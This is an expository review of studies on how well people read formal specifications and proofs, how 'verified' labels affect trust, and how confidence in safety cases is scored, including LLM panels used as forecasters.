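The MIT participants were mostly novices. In the 1990s, Vinter, Loomes and Kornbrot, in *Applying Software Metrics to Formal Specifications*, tested 120 people who had all been trained in logic and knew Z, a notation for specifying software. They were academics, students and software professionals, with an average of more than four years' experience of Z. One puzzle concerned a nuclear reactor:

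coolertemp > Maxtemp ⇒ ¬(reactor status = Ok)

In words, if the cooler is too hot, the status is not "Ok". Participants learned that the status was not "Ok" and had to say what followed about the temperature. The correct answer is "nothing", because something else could have gone wrong, but it is tempting to answer that the cooler is too hot.

Each puzzle had four possible answers, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. In the experiment on "if … then" rules, accuracy ranged from 98% on the easiest type of inference to 73% on the hardest. On some versions of the reactor-type puzzle, up to 45% of a group drew the invalid conclusion. Scores were much higher than in the MIT experiments, but each puzzle needed only one step of reasoning.

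In this experiment people did better when the variables had realistic names (90%) than when the rules were about colours and shapes (79%). Vinter and colleagues warn against generalising from this result, because the abstract group often did better in their other experiments. With realistic names, readers can end up answering from what they know about reactors instead of from the formula. Experience helped more reliably than realistic names did. But several people often made the same mistake on the same puzzle, and the researchers point out that colleagues reviewing each other's work may miss such shared errors. An overseer should therefore not treat five signatures on a specification as five independent checks.

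Linear temporal logic (LTL) is closer to what verifiers of robots and software use today. It resembles STL without the numerical time limits. G means "always", F means "at some point" and X means "in the next step". Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues began the work reported in *Little Tricky Logic* (2022) after a speaker at a research talk made a mistake while introducing LTL and nobody in the audience noticed. They asked students and researchers to translate short formulas into English and English sentences into formulas. *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, by Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, extended the surveys to new groups, including researchers at a symposium on temporal logic. Participants wrote their own answers, so they had almost no chance of being right by luck.

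| Who answered | Wrong when putting a formula into English | Wrong when writing a formula | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic students, 2021 | 23% | 47% | Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues |
| Researchers who had used or studied LTL, 2021 | 15% | 28% | Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues |
| Logic students, 2022 | 24% | 47% | Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues |
| Engineering students new to LTL, 2022 | 39% | 63% | Greenman, Prasad and colleagues |
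| Researchers at the symposium, 2023 | 20% | 34% | Greenman, Prasad and colleagues |

The questions varied between surveys, so small differences between rows mean little. But in every group people made more mistakes writing formulas than reading them, and even specialists misread about one short formula in five or six.

Some of these misreadings would matter a great deal in a safety rule. Many people, researchers among them, read "always" into formulas that don't contain it. Consider

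alarm ⇒ X(shutdown)

The linear temporal logic formula `alarm → X shutdown` applies only to the first moment of operation, so a system could satisfy it and ignore every later alarm. Readers may take it to mean "whenever the alarm sounds, the system shuts down in the next step", but that meaning requires a G ("always") in front of the formula.

People also misread "until". *Eventually, Understanding* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "no cookie until the homework is done". In LTL, this rule also requires the homework to get done at some point, so a child who never does it and never gets a cookie has broken the rule. About half of one class of logic students and nine of the eleven in another missed this requirement. Other readers wrongly assume that the rule requires the child to take a cookie once the homework is done.

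Even the symposium researchers had trouble with "red is on exactly once". Several wrote a formula meaning that at some point red is on and it never comes on again, which allows red to have been on any number of times before. In a specification for payments, the same mistake would allow duplicates, as IronFleet's specification did.

### Mathematicians and ordinary written proofs

Most mathematical proofs are written for people and leave out steps that the reader is supposed to fill in. Students find it hard to judge their validity. Inglis and Alcock, in *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, cite earlier work in which eight undergraduates did no better than chance at deciding whether four short arguments were valid. When eight mathematicians judged the same arguments, they were unanimous on only two, with one mathematician dissenting on a third and two on the fourth.

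Inglis and Alcock tracked the eye movements of undergraduates and mathematicians as they read proofs. The undergraduates spent a larger share of their time on surface features such as formulas. The mathematicians looked back and forth between consecutive lines more often, which suggests that they were trying to work out unstated reasons why each line followed from the last. Readers don't have to do this with a complete formal proof, because it includes those reasons.

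Experts can also differ over how large a gap an author may leave in a proof. For *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs* (2013), Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues showed 109 research mathematicians an argument from undergraduate calculus. The mathematicians disagreed substantially about whether it was a valid proof, and applied mathematicians accepted it more often than pure mathematicians. Those who rejected it were more confident than those who accepted it. That is reasonable, since a reader can usually point to a flaw when rejecting a proof but can only report not having found one when accepting it.

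Weber and Czocher (2019) report more reassuring results in *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof*. They asked 94 mathematicians about five arguments and found strong agreement on typical proofs. The mathematicians disagreed about a visual argument and a computer-assisted one, but they knew that colleagues might judge these differently. These disagreements therefore don't show that mathematicians can't recognise a proof.

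Who readers think wrote a proof can also affect how they judge it. In *The role of authorial context in mathematicians' evaluations of proof*, nine mathematicians judged identical arguments differently depending on whether the stated author was a mathematician or a student. The study did not test AI authorship, but readers might judge an AI-written proof more harshly or more generously than it deserves.

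### Do better formats or newer studies change the picture?

No independent group appears to have repeated either MIT experiment. The clearest contrast is with *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025), in which people without training in logic used a structured interface to ask about the behaviour of an AI agent driving among other cars. They did very well at forming queries in a version of LTL and at interpreting queries, though some confused "behind" with "in front of" and some ignored constraints they found hard to understand. This result doesn't contradict the MIT findings, because describing a behaviour one wants to see is easier than deciding whether a rule excludes every bad behaviour.

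Studies of ready-made sentence patterns are similarly encouraging. In a study by Czepa, Amiri and colleagues, 215 participants turned compliance rules into formal ones more correctly with patterns than in LTL. Henkel, Hauff and colleagues, in *An Empirical Study of the Intuitive Understanding of a Formal Pattern Language*, found that people understood the commonly used patterns well, but cautioned against assuming that a pattern's intuitive meaning matches its formal one. Patterns probably reduce mistakes about what a rule says. In the capture-the-flag experiment, people also had to work out what the rule would allow on a particular map, and the near-English version didn't help.

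Language models can now write specifications in bulk, but there is little evidence on how well people check them. In *SpecSyn* (2026), 17 graduate students trained in the notation rated AI-written specifications about as highly as reference ones, both for helping them understand a program and for capturing its purpose. These ratings don't show whether the students would have noticed a missing condition. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) still treats judging whether an AI-written formula matches the original requirement as a central challenge for non-experts.

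### How much do the objections weaken the findings?

The low average in the first MIT experiment, which had 62 participants, is uncertain by only about 5 points either way. Because of sample size, the comparison between experts' confidence and their accuracy is much less certain, as is the comparison between the three learning groups.

The tasks were also artificial. Real specifications are longer, which should make them harder to read, but real reviewers know their domain and have more than a few minutes. Siu and colleagues decline to estimate performance at work from their figures. The share of invalid rules in their test was more realistic, since half were invalid and nearly half of the AI-written specifications that Ma and colleagues audited also failed.

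A stronger objection is that the participants had no tools. An engineer would not normally trace paths by eye, and a model checker (a program that searches every possible behaviour) could have answered the MIT questions outright, because the conditions for winning are easy to write as a formula. But the researchers used winning as a stand-in for intentions that are hard to write down, such as "watch out for nearby cyclists". For those, a tool can find behaviours that a rule allows, but a person still has to recognise which are bad. The experiments therefore mainly show how well people read specifications without help. When an assurance rests on "our experts reviewed the specification", it is worth asking what tools the experts used.

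Finally, hardly any of the participants check specifications for a living. Even formal methods experts mostly write rules, and looking for ways around a rule is a different skill. One participant in Hurley and colleagues' study came up with a good method unprompted, which was to imagine that the robot was "suicidal" and trying to get caught, then ask whether the rule would stop it. Hurley and colleagues suggest testing lawyers, compliance officers and forensic accountants, who are used to looking for conduct that follows the letter of a rule but defeats its purpose.

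## What do people conclude when told that a system is formally verified?

Most people who rely on a verified system will never read its specification. They see a sentence on a website or an icon beside a button and draw their own conclusions. They may say they trust the system more, act differently (for instance, by handing over more money), or form a belief about what the proof covers. Any of these can happen without the others. For example, a client might wrongly believe that "verified" rules out losses and still keep her savings elsewhere because she dislikes automated advice.

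Direct evidence on how non-experts respond to formal verification comes mainly from two studies, one about a password manager and one about a financial adviser. A larger study of secure hardware measured people's beliefs about what the protection covers much more carefully than either, but it did not involve proofs.

### A password manager that is "mathematically correct"

In *Are Users More Willing to Use Formally Verified Password Managers?*, Carreira, Ferreira and colleagues (2025) asked 200 people online what would make them more willing to use a password manager, a program that generates and stores passwords. They avoided the term "formal verification" and described a product as "mathematically correct, that is, its features are as trustworthy as a mathematical proof". Participants rated this claim alongside six other selling points.

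| Selling point | Agreed that it would make them more willing |
|---|---|
| Easy for beginners | 87.0% |
| Mathematically correct | 86.5% |
| Made by a trustworthy and familiar company | 81.5% |
| Free | 78.0% |
| Certified by the "Password Manager Security Group" | 76.5% |
| Comes with support materials such as tutorials | 73.5% |
| Inexpensive | 69.0% |

The researchers invented the Password Manager Security Group to test whether people would approve of anything that sounded good, and about three-quarters approved of it. The ten-point gap between the proof and this invented certifier is therefore a better guide than the 86.5% to how many people a proof would win over, though the gap may partly reflect the word "trustworthy" in the description of the proof. Most pairs of selling points did not differ significantly.

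The paper appeared at a software engineering conference in November 2025. In a thesis proposal, *The Limits of Education in Driving Adoption of Security Technologies*, Carreira (2026) gives the same percentages but writes that the "mathematically correct" description significantly increased willingness. The survey can't show an increase, because every participant rated the same seven selling points and nobody rated a password manager without that description.

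When Carreira and colleagues asked for reasons, about a third of participants mentioned mathematics, and one wrote that "mathematics doesn't lie". Over half mentioned security. One participant expected to be harder to hack because the program would create more secure passwords. A proof can cover such security properties, but a program can be "mathematically correct" without having them. For example, a password generator might be proven to always follow the user's settings. That proof would still hold if a user asked for four characters and got a weak password.

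The survey also described failures and asked which would make people stop using the product. It found that 96% of participants would stop if someone could read their stored passwords, but only 54.5% would stop if the generator ignored their settings. Yet following the settings is one of the easiest properties to specify. When the researchers tested designs for a verification icon, their example of a verified property was that passwords meet the minimum length. Users could therefore take a truthful label to mean that nobody can read their stored passwords, when it only means that the generator follows their settings.

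The clearest evidence about scope comes from the researchers' interviews before the survey. Ten people tried a version of the password manager Bitwarden with a green verification icon next to certain features. When asked what the icon meant, five mentioned formal verification and five mentioned security, for example that the passwords were safe. Six correctly named the generator and the storage as verified features. Three thought the whole product was verified, one of them because "I saw the icon in several places."

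Over-attribution of scope means believing that a guarantee covers more than it does. Three people out of ten is very weak evidence for it, and the design may have encouraged the mistake. Carreira and colleagues made the icon green because people in English-speaking countries associate the color with safety, and they discussed whether users might confuse the icon with the browser padlock. They acknowledge that their explanations may have led participants to confuse verification with security, which is why the survey left the term out.

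Carreira's thesis proposal makes the stronger claim that participants consistently overestimated what the guarantee covers, and it counts the survey answers about security as evidence. But the survey had no question about what the proof covered, and someone who wrote "more secure" may have meant only that fewer bugs make a break-in less likely, which is reasonable.

### A financial adviser with a proof

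Tausch and colleagues asked 520 people in Germany to imagine inheriting €100,000 and deciding how much of it to let an online bank's adviser invest. A comparison group got FinBot, an AI adviser, with no information about its quality. Others got FinBot with either a certificate from TÜV, a German inspection agency best known for testing cars, or a label calling it mathematically proven. The rest got a human adviser with a professional certificate.

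| Adviser | Mean trust (1 to 5) | Felt understanding (1 to 5) | Mean investment | Median investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FinBot, no label | 3.16 | 2.95 | €51,673 | €50,000 |
| FinBot, certified | 3.06 | 3.16 | €54,454 | €50,000 |
| FinBot, proven | 3.04 | 3.30 | €56,020 | €65,000 |
| Human, certified | 3.27 | 3.25 | €59,696 | €62,500 |

The researchers had predicted that trust would be lowest with no label, higher with a certificate and highest with a proof. Instead, trust fell very slightly in that order, and the differences were not significant. Mistrust and perceived dependability also hardly varied.

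The paper's title asks whether verification is "decisive for investment behavior". Investment did not differ significantly between the three versions of FinBot (p = 0.42). If the labels had no effect, chance would produce differences at least this large about 42% of the time. The paper's discussion emphasizes the higher median for the proven adviser, but the median is a poor guide here because people like round numbers. Many chose €50,000 or €80,000, so a few people changing their minds can move the median a long way.

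A rough calculation from the means suggests that people invested between €3,000 less and €12,000 more with the proof than with no label. The label could still have a modest effect on behaviour, which a larger study might find. It might also divide people, since 7.5% of those with the proven adviser invested nothing, compared with 5.4% of those who saw no label, although this difference too could easily be chance. The only significant difference in investment between advisers was that people gave the human more than they gave the three AI advisers taken together, which the researchers had not predicted. As predicted, people who reported more trust invested more, and people who reported more mistrust invested less.

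People who saw the proven label did feel they understood the adviser better than people who saw no label. They agreed more with questionnaire statements such as "I have an idea of how [the system] works". Tausch and colleagues regard this as a benefit. However, people learned from the label only that FinBot's correct functioning had a formal proof, not how FinBot picks investments, and the study didn't test whether anyone's understanding was accurate. The result could just as well be a warning, because a client who feels she already knows an adviser's limits has less reason to look them up.

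The researchers then told participants that five years had passed. Half heard that the adviser had made 10% a year, and half heard that it had lost 3% a year. Those told of losses trusted the adviser much less (by 1.25 standard deviations) and rated its dependability at 3.4 out of 7, compared with 4.9 among those told of gains. The proof didn't cover profit, so a loss doesn't contradict it. But participants had some reason to trust the adviser less, because they were told that an unsuccessful strategy, as well as bad markets, had caused the loss.

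Tausch and colleagues also expected the proven adviser to lose more trust than the others because the label had raised expectations, but they found no clear sign of this. The drop in trust did vary between advisers (p = 0.038), but no two advisers differed significantly. If anything, the human adviser may have lost the most trust.

### Secure hardware and the threats it doesn't stop

A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a computer that keeps a program and its data safe from other software on the same machine. Like a proof, it gives a strong guarantee against some threats and none against others. It can stop malware from reading a patient's records, for example, but it can't stop a researcher with legitimate access from selling them.

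McCall, Carreira and colleagues (2026), in *You do understand that people don't trust technology?*, tested explanations of this technology on 966 people in two surveys. In the first, 469 people imagined joining a medical study or buying a smart home device. Each read one of twelve short explanations and then judged ten statements true or false, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. They were right 86.5% of the time about what the hardware protects, but only 71.5% of the time about its limits.

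While 87.2% of participants knew that the research or development team could access their data, only 57.2% realised that the same team could steal it for personal gain. Some participants also believed that the hardware guarantees correct results, and people could easily make the same mistake about a verified program.

McCall and colleagues offer a second explanation for the gap. Participants could answer most of the questions about protection by remembering the text, but they had to reason out the answers to the questions about limits. The study can't separate the two explanations. An overseer faces much the same difficulty either way, because no label can list everything that a guarantee leaves out.

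In the second survey, the researchers gave some of the 497 participants a page of frequently asked questions explaining how the hardware works, how to tell that it is working and where people use it. These participants did better on some questions about protection but seemed to do worse on questions about its limits. Only two of the 40 comparisons on limits showed a significant decline, which could easily happen by chance. However, their answers were worse in 32 of the 40, so the pattern deserves a proper test. If extra technical detail made people feel better informed without telling them where the protection ends, that would fit with Tausch and colleagues' finding.

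Better explanations had almost no effect on people's willingness to take part in the study or buy the device. In the first survey, between 20% and 22% were definitely willing and about half might be, with no significant difference between the explanations. In the second survey, information about the hardware made people more confident in it. Of those who received the information, 80.3% said the hardware's use made them feel their data was safe, compared with 52.3% of those who received none. But they were no more willing to join the study or buy the device.

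Their comments help explain why. Many worried about hackers, dishonest staff, or what would happen to their data later. Several disliked the word "trusted" in the technology's name, and a few became suspicious when they read that researchers were still looking for ways to check such programs, which suggested to them that bugs remained. McCall and colleagues conclude that people were right not to treat secure hardware as enough to keep their data safe. The lack of change in willingness may therefore be a sign of good judgement, and an overseer should not call the explanation a failure, even though a company that wants more customers would.

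### Why the studies disagree

Participants said that a proof would make them more willing to use a password manager, but neither the proven label nor the hardware explanations had much effect on people. Carreira attributes the difference between the password and hardware studies to how well the message fits what people already believe. The phrase "mathematically correct" appeals to their respect for mathematics, whereas secure hardware doesn't address their worries.

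That may be part of the explanation, but how the researchers asked probably matters more. The password survey named a desirable property and asked people directly whether they would like it. Few people would say they dislike a proof of correctness. In the other two studies, the researchers gave different groups different information and compared their answers, so people had to notice the information and use it without prompting. According to Tausch and colleagues, an earlier study by Wischnewski and colleagues found both results. In that study, people rated formal verification as a more important seal for an AI system than seals for transparency or training data, but a seal promising a mathematical proof did not make them trust the system more.

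A developer who surveys customers about formal verification will probably hear that they want it, but will learn very little about whether they will behave differently once they have it.

The adviser study may also have missed a real effect. Tausch and colleagues point out that they barely explained formal verification and that participants had no money at stake. They plan a follow-up with a fuller explanation and real incentives. A label alone may also have too little effect. *LeanSide* (2026) reports a test of a system that checks students' proofs. Marking a whole proof as verified did not immediately reassure students who doubted it.

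A different limitation of the hardware study is that every participant read that the technology protected their data, even those who got no explanation of it. The study therefore shows that explaining the hardware makes little difference to willingness, but not whether the hardware itself does. An earlier study of home devices by Musale and colleagues found that people who understood the technology were more comfortable sharing data under some conditions. But people who are already comfortable with technology may find it easier to understand, so this result doesn't show that explanations make people more comfortable.

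None of these studies involved a real decision. The closest task was dividing an imaginary inheritance. The studies also didn't include regulators or corporate buyers, who decide on behalf of many others and might have more patience for the details.

### Seals and padlocks

Research on website seals of approval, which have been in use since the 1990s, offers a longer record of how people read a badge. In Tausch and colleagues' summary, one study found that seals on shopping sites raised trust and eased customers' worries, while another found no effect. A "trust tipping point" might explain the difference. A seal may help a site that people find somewhat doubtful but add nothing once they trust the site enough. If this also applies to verification, a proof would do little for an established bank's reputation and more for an unknown start-up's. The adviser study didn't vary the bank's reputation,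 so it can't test this.

The research on scope is more worrying. Tausch and colleagues describe Houston and Taylor's 1999 study of WebTrust, a seal that accountants awarded to online shops for sound business and security practices. Customers who saw the seal expected better products. A client who expects better returns because an adviser has a proof is making a very similar inference. Other early work found that people relied too heavily on such seals and misinterpreted them.

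The browser padlock is probably the most familiar example. It showed that the connection to a website was encrypted, so outsiders couldn't read it, but not that the site was honest. Google replaced the padlock in Chrome with a neutral settings icon in 2023. By then even fraudulent sites normally used encryption, and many people still took the padlock as a sign that a site was trustworthy. Carreira's thesis proposal, which includes a review of 114 studies on communicating security to users, reports that research has consistently found misconceptions about the certificates behind encrypted connections.

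On fraudulent sites with encrypted connections, the padlock correctly indicated encryption but still misled people. A "verified" badge could do the same. If AI makes proofs easy to produce, as ARIA hopes, a dishonest developer could prove a trivial property of a harmful program and display the badge. Tausch and colleagues mention the argument that a proof should be hard to misuse as a signal because it takes so much effort to produce, but that protection weakens as the effort falls.

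A verification label can also stay in place after the checks behind it have lapsed. *Verified, not generated* (2026) describes a university course in which AI-written study materials were labelled "expert-verified". Students' accounts suggested that the label replaced their own checking, and that they trusted it because they knew the checker from tutorials. The paper warns that such a label could keep its effect even if the checking became careless. Proof-checking software avoids that problem, but developers can still update a program and keep the old label without repeating the proof. Users of a verified product also rarely know anyone who has read its specification, so they lack the personal connection these students relied on.

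### Does mathematics persuade by its look?

Some people in the password survey seemed to value mathematics for its own sake. *The nonsense math effect* (Eriksson, 2012) tested whether mathematics impresses readers even when it means nothing. Eriksson recruited 200 Americans with postgraduate degrees and experience of reading research, and asked each to rate the quality of two published studies from their abstracts, on a scale from 0 to 100. One study was about food sharing among islanders and the other about job seekers with criminal records. Eriksson added a sentence to one of the abstracts, chosen at random, announcing a mathematical model of "sequential effects", with an equation from an unrelated paper on reaction times.

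| Field of degree | People | Average gain from the added equation |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science or technology | 69 | −1.3 points |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 points |
| Humanities or social science | 84 | 6.6 points |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 points |
| All | 200 | 4.7 points |

The gains were significant overall, for humanities and social science, and for the "other" group. The effect was at least as strong among people who had read more than 100 research reports as among those who had read 10 to 100. Eriksson suspects that people without mathematical training couldn't judge the equation and gave it the benefit of the doubt, but he notes that the groups may have differed in other ways.

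The experiment had no group that saw a meaningless sentence without mathematics. The added sentence contained an equation but also announced an extra result, so some of the gain may have come from the impression that the researchers had done more work. Direct replications are hard to find. The closest support Eriksson cites is a 2008 study by Weisberg and colleagues, in which irrelevant neuroscience made explanations of psychological findings more satisfying to non-experts but not to neuroscientists.

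The evidence does not show that a formula on a safety report would win over executives without mathematical training. Eriksson's participants judged the quality of research and had nothing at stake. When Tausch and colleagues used the authority of mathematics to recommend a product, trust didn't rise. That difference may arise because their participants read about a proof rather than evaluating an equation. A safety report full of formulas is more like Eriksson's abstracts than like a badge, so the risk of being swayed by formulas probably applies more to regulators and managers who read such reports than to ordinary customers.

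Authority can sway even trained mathematicians. Inglis and Mejia-Ramos (2009), in *The effect of authority on the persuasiveness of mathematical arguments*, ran three experiments with students and research mathematicians, the first with 190 mathematicians and 194 undergraduates. In some situations, both groups found an argument more persuasive when it came with an expert mathematician's name than when it was anonymous. The researchers propose that an expert's name matters only when a reader is already unsure whether the argument works.

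This deference can be reasonable, because a reputation is evidence, though weaker evidence than a checked proof. Inglis and Mejia-Ramos quote one mathematician's view that Grigori Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem about three-dimensional shapes, "must be right" because Perelman's earlier work had been reliable and other experts would have found any mistake.

If their explanation also holds outside mathematics, the name attached to a formal proof could strongly influence overseers, such as clients or executives, who can't follow the proof and so are always unsure whether it works. An independent checker can settle doubts about the proof but not about the specification, and a respected name may discourage people from questioning the specification.

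## Can confidence in a safety argument be reduced to one score?

An overseer who can't follow a proof may ask for a number instead, such as "assessors are 95% confident that the adviser is fit for retail clients". Such a score can cover more than a proof, because the safety case behind it may include evidence about the specification, the assumptions and the running system. It is also easy to compare with a pass mark. But someone has to choose its input numbers and the rule for combining them, and either choice can greatly change the score.

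### The chance of harm and confidence in the argument

A safety claim can contain a probability that is separate from the assessors' confidence in the argument for it. Suppose developers claim that the chance of a low-risk portfolio losing a tenth of its value in a year is below 1 in 10,000, and assessors are 80% confident in the argument for this claim. The remaining 20% is the assessors' doubt about the argument, not the chance of a loss. Ord and colleagues' formula includes this doubt separately from the risk itself.

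Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, compare this kind of confidence to confidence in a weather forecast. A forecaster whose past predictions of sun were wrong one time in 20 can be 95% confident in a new prediction of sun. They add that a developer can give up a strong claim for a better-supported one. It is easier to argue that "the chance of damage above a stated sum is below a stated percentage" than that "this system poses no cyber risk", so the first claim may get a higher score even though it is weaker. An overseer therefore can't compare the scores of two systems without comparing the claims.

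### How assessors combine the numbers

In most methods, assessors give each piece of evidence a probability or grade, combine these into a figure for the claim the evidence supports, and repeat this up the argument until they reach the top claim.

Suppose one part of the adviser's safety case claims that the program recommends suitable portfolios. This claim needs both a correct proof and a correct specification. A checker has confirmed the proof, so the assessors give it 1.0. They doubt that the specification describes what cautious clients need, so they give it 0.2. Two simple rules then produce very different scores:

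equal average: (1.0 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.6

product: 1.0 × 0.2 = 0.2

The product is the sensible answer here, because certainty about the proof can't make up for a wrong specification. With the average, a specification known to be wrong would still get a score of 0.5 if the proof were certain. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016) describes a similar published technique, which takes a weighted average of "Specification Correct" and "Proof Correct". The technique reports results in five grades, and 0.5 would fall in the middle of "Medium".

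A more cautious rule is to add up the doubts and subtract the total from 1. Each doubt is 1 minus the probability, so the proof contributes 0 and the specification 0.8. The result is 0.2, the same as the product in this case.

A Bayesian network gives assessors more freedom. For each claim, they fill in a table of how probable the claim is under every combination of true and false premises. They might enter 0.99 for a correct proof of a correct specification and 0.05 for a correct proof of a wrong one. The score would then be 0.2 × 0.99 + 0.8 × 0.05, or about 0.24. That score is reasonable, but the tables take a lot of work. One technique that Graydon and Holloway examined needs nine input probabilities for every step of reasoning, and a large safety case could have thousands of steps.

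Dempster-Shafer theory separates evidence against a claim from a lack of evidence. Assessors divide a total of 1 between support for the claim, evidence against it and uncertainty. In an example that Graydon and Holloway recalculated, an analysis of how components could fail gets 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2, and test results get 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. The assessors multiply every share of one by every share of the other. They discard the combinations in which the two contradict each other, which come to 0.19, and scale up what is left:

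support = (0.7 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.5) / (1 − 0.19) ≈ 0.815

Two imperfect pieces of evidence that mostly agree therefore count for more together than either does alone. This rule is meant for evidence about the same claim. An assessor who mistakenly used it to combine the proof and the specification would get a score of 1.0.

### Why seven strong parts can make a weak whole

Products don't let strong evidence make up for weak evidence, but they fall quickly as an argument grows. If seven independent parts must all hold and each has a probability of 95%, the whole has a probability of

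0.95⁷ ≈ 0.70

For overall confidence to reach 95%, each of the seven parts would need about 99.3%, because 0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95. Adding the doubts gives almost the same requirement, since seven doubts of 0.7% total about 5%.

Barrett and colleagues made this calculation for a fragment of a safety case about cyber misuse (using an AI system to help with hacking). The claim is that the developer would need at most seven days to detect a new type of AI-enabled attack and take the system offline. Monitoring has to detect the attack within a day, staff have to revise the safety case within five days, and the system has to be offline a day later. There are four further assumptions, including that a test of the emergency procedure resembled real conditions, which makes seven parts in total.

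With made-up probabilities of between 60% and 90% for the seven parts, the product came to about 17%. The sum of doubts method subtracts the total doubt, here 1.5, from 1. This gave a negative number, which Barrett and colleagues rounded up to zero. They think 99.3% would be very hard to reach for any of these parts, since one of them requires a forecast of whether executives would switch off a profitable system. A full safety case is much larger than this fragment. With 100 independent parts at 99.3% each, the product would be only about 50%.

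The product is also correct only if the parts are independent, and they often aren't. The same team may run both the monitoring and the shutdown on the same budget, so if one works, the other probably does too. The sum of doubts doesn't require independence, although Barrett and colleagues write that it does. It gives the lowest probability consistent with the figures, however the parts are related, which is 65% for seven parts at 95%. If the parts always held or failed together, the probability would be 95%. An overseer who sees "70%" is therefore seeing one value from a range of 30 percentage points, which the assessors reached by assuming independence.

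Careful developers can also get lower scores. If a developer notices an unstated assumption and adds it to the argument, the product falls, even though the argument is more complete. An overseer comparing scores could easily favour the developer who had thought of fewer things that might go wrong. Barrett and colleagues report that the method they used lets assessors raise a score to allow for this, but the size of the increase is a matter of judgement.

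### What NASA's reviewers found

Graydon and Holloway, of NASA's Langley Research Center, reviewed twelve published techniques for scoring safety arguments. Five used Bayesian networks, six used Dempster-Shafer theory or closely related methods, and one used weighted averages. They first tried to reproduce each technique's worked example. Then they altered the example to describe a system that nobody should accept without further investigation, and checked whether the score changed.

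They found counterexamples to nine of the twelve techniques. This doesn't mean that the other three passed. Two came without a worked example that the reviewers could reproduce, and the third had an example they couldn't adapt. With six techniques, good evidence for one claim could mask missing or contrary evidence elsewhere. These are some of the changes they tried:

| Technique | What changed | Score before | Score after |
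|---|---|---|---|
| Dempster-Shafer | Someone entered the wrong premises for one of 20 proofs | 0.801 | 0.765 |
| Dempster-Shafer | Operating records showed one hazard occurring far too often | 0.801 | 0.777 |
| Bayesian network with averages | A critical airspeed sensor failed too often | Mostly "High" | Mostly "Medium" |
| Bayesian network | Confidence that the list of hazards was complete fell from 99.9% to 0.1% | 90.0% | 86.4% |

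The first row matters most for formal verification. The proof was valid but proved the wrong thing, so one of the 21 hazards had not been shown to be under control. The score hardly moved because the technique averaged over all 21. An overseer with a pass mark of 0.75 would have approved the system both times.

The reviewers also argue that scores can depend on how analysts divide up hazards. They merged 19 of the 21 hazards into one, without changing the system or the evidence, and report that the score fell from 0.765 to 0.079. The second figure appears to be a mistake. The technique's formula averages the three remaining hazards, which gives 0.555, and dividing by 21 instead of 3 gives 0.079. The objection is weaker with the corrected figure but still holds, since merging the hazards lowers the score by 0.21. Giving the merged hazard 19 times the weight would restore the original score,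 but the technique has no guidance on choosing weights.

Another technique scored a list of hazards using questions about the people who compiled it. One question was whether there was "information on the competency of the personnel". Graydon and Holloway imagined a list compiled by two engineers with a long, well-documented record of incompetence. The list would earn a very high score because the answer to this question would be yes.

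Multiplying confidence scores also caused problems. One technique that does this gave very low confidence in a system even when confidence in the handling of each of its 20 hazards was high or better. As a result, it scored a system with ordinary small doubts much the same as one with direct evidence of danger, so a pass mark strict enough to reject the second system would also reject the first.

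Only two of the techniques had any empirical support. For one, 31 master's students judged simple arguments, and their answers differed from the technique's by roughly one grade on its scales, about as much as they differed from their own earlier answers. But the researchers had used the same data to tune the technique, so this result may overstate how well it matches people's judgments. The support for the other was expert opinion, not a test of its accuracy. After a presentation, 13 of 21 safety experts agreed that it would make assessments more accurate, and the other eight were neutral.

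Graydon and Holloway don't blame probability theory. A technique could fail on extreme cases and still beat unaided judgement on average, but its proponents would have to show this with experiments or accident records. Few of the papers explain what score would justify putting a system into service. Working engineers seem to share these doubts. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 practitioners, of whom 13 viewed quantitative methods negatively and one viewed them positively.

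### Looking for defeaters before calculating

The main reply comes from Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's method, Assurance 2.0. As Barrett and colleagues explain it, assessors may calculate a score only after they have judged the argument sound. They first build the case for safety, in which each step has to follow logically and each piece of evidence has to be strong enough for its claim. Then they search for defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt part of the argument. Finally, they decide whether any small remaining doubts are acceptable.

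Defeaters come in three types, illustrated here with the toy adviser. The first is direct evidence against the safety claim, such as a client with a tolerance of 3 receiving 23% shares. The second undermines the evidence for the claim, such as a discovery that someone ran the proof on an old version of the program. The third is a reason to doubt what follows from the evidence, even if the evidence is sound. For instance, a correct proof doesn't protect a nervous client who misreads the question.

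Until the assessors have dealt with a defeater, every claim that depends on the affected part counts as unsupported, including the top-level claim. In the NASA example, the wrongly entered premises would leave the safety claim unsupported, and 20 well-handled hazards couldn't mask the problem. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore expect the NASA criticisms not to apply to their method. They add that their ways of combining probabilities err on the low side.

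The reply is convincing within limits, but Bloomfield and Rushby themselves concede that the absolute value of a score means little. They recommend using scores to compare versions of an argument or to decide where more work would help most, and Barrett and colleagues came to agree after trying the method. In their example, resolving a doubt about attack monitoring would raise the product from 0.17 to 0.25, while resolving one about the emergency shutdown would raise it only to 0.20. That comparison can help a safety team decide which doubt to work on first, but a regulator can't use the 0.25 to decide whether to allow the system.

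The method also works only if somebody finds the defeaters. If nobody noticed that a premise had been entered wrongly, the argument would still look sound and the score would still be high.

### Asking panels of language models for the probabilities

Every method needs a probability for each piece of evidence. Human experts can estimate these, but they are slow, expensive and often disagree. In the Delphi method, a standard way to question them, experts give estimates separately, read an anonymous summary of each other's reasons, and revise their estimates over several rounds. The process typically takes months.

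Barrett and colleagues replaced the experts with 50 copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, each playing a role such as economist or policy analyst. On 100 forecasting questions, the panel's probabilities were better calibrated than those of Metaculus, a forecasting website. They then asked the panel how likely eight proposed defeaters of a cyber misuse case were to hold up. Seven of the answers were between 62% and 73%, and repeated runs varied by only a few points. Barrett and colleagues count this consistency as an advantage, but copies of one model can repeat the same mistake. The similarity of the seven answers may also mean that the panel could barely distinguish between the defeaters.

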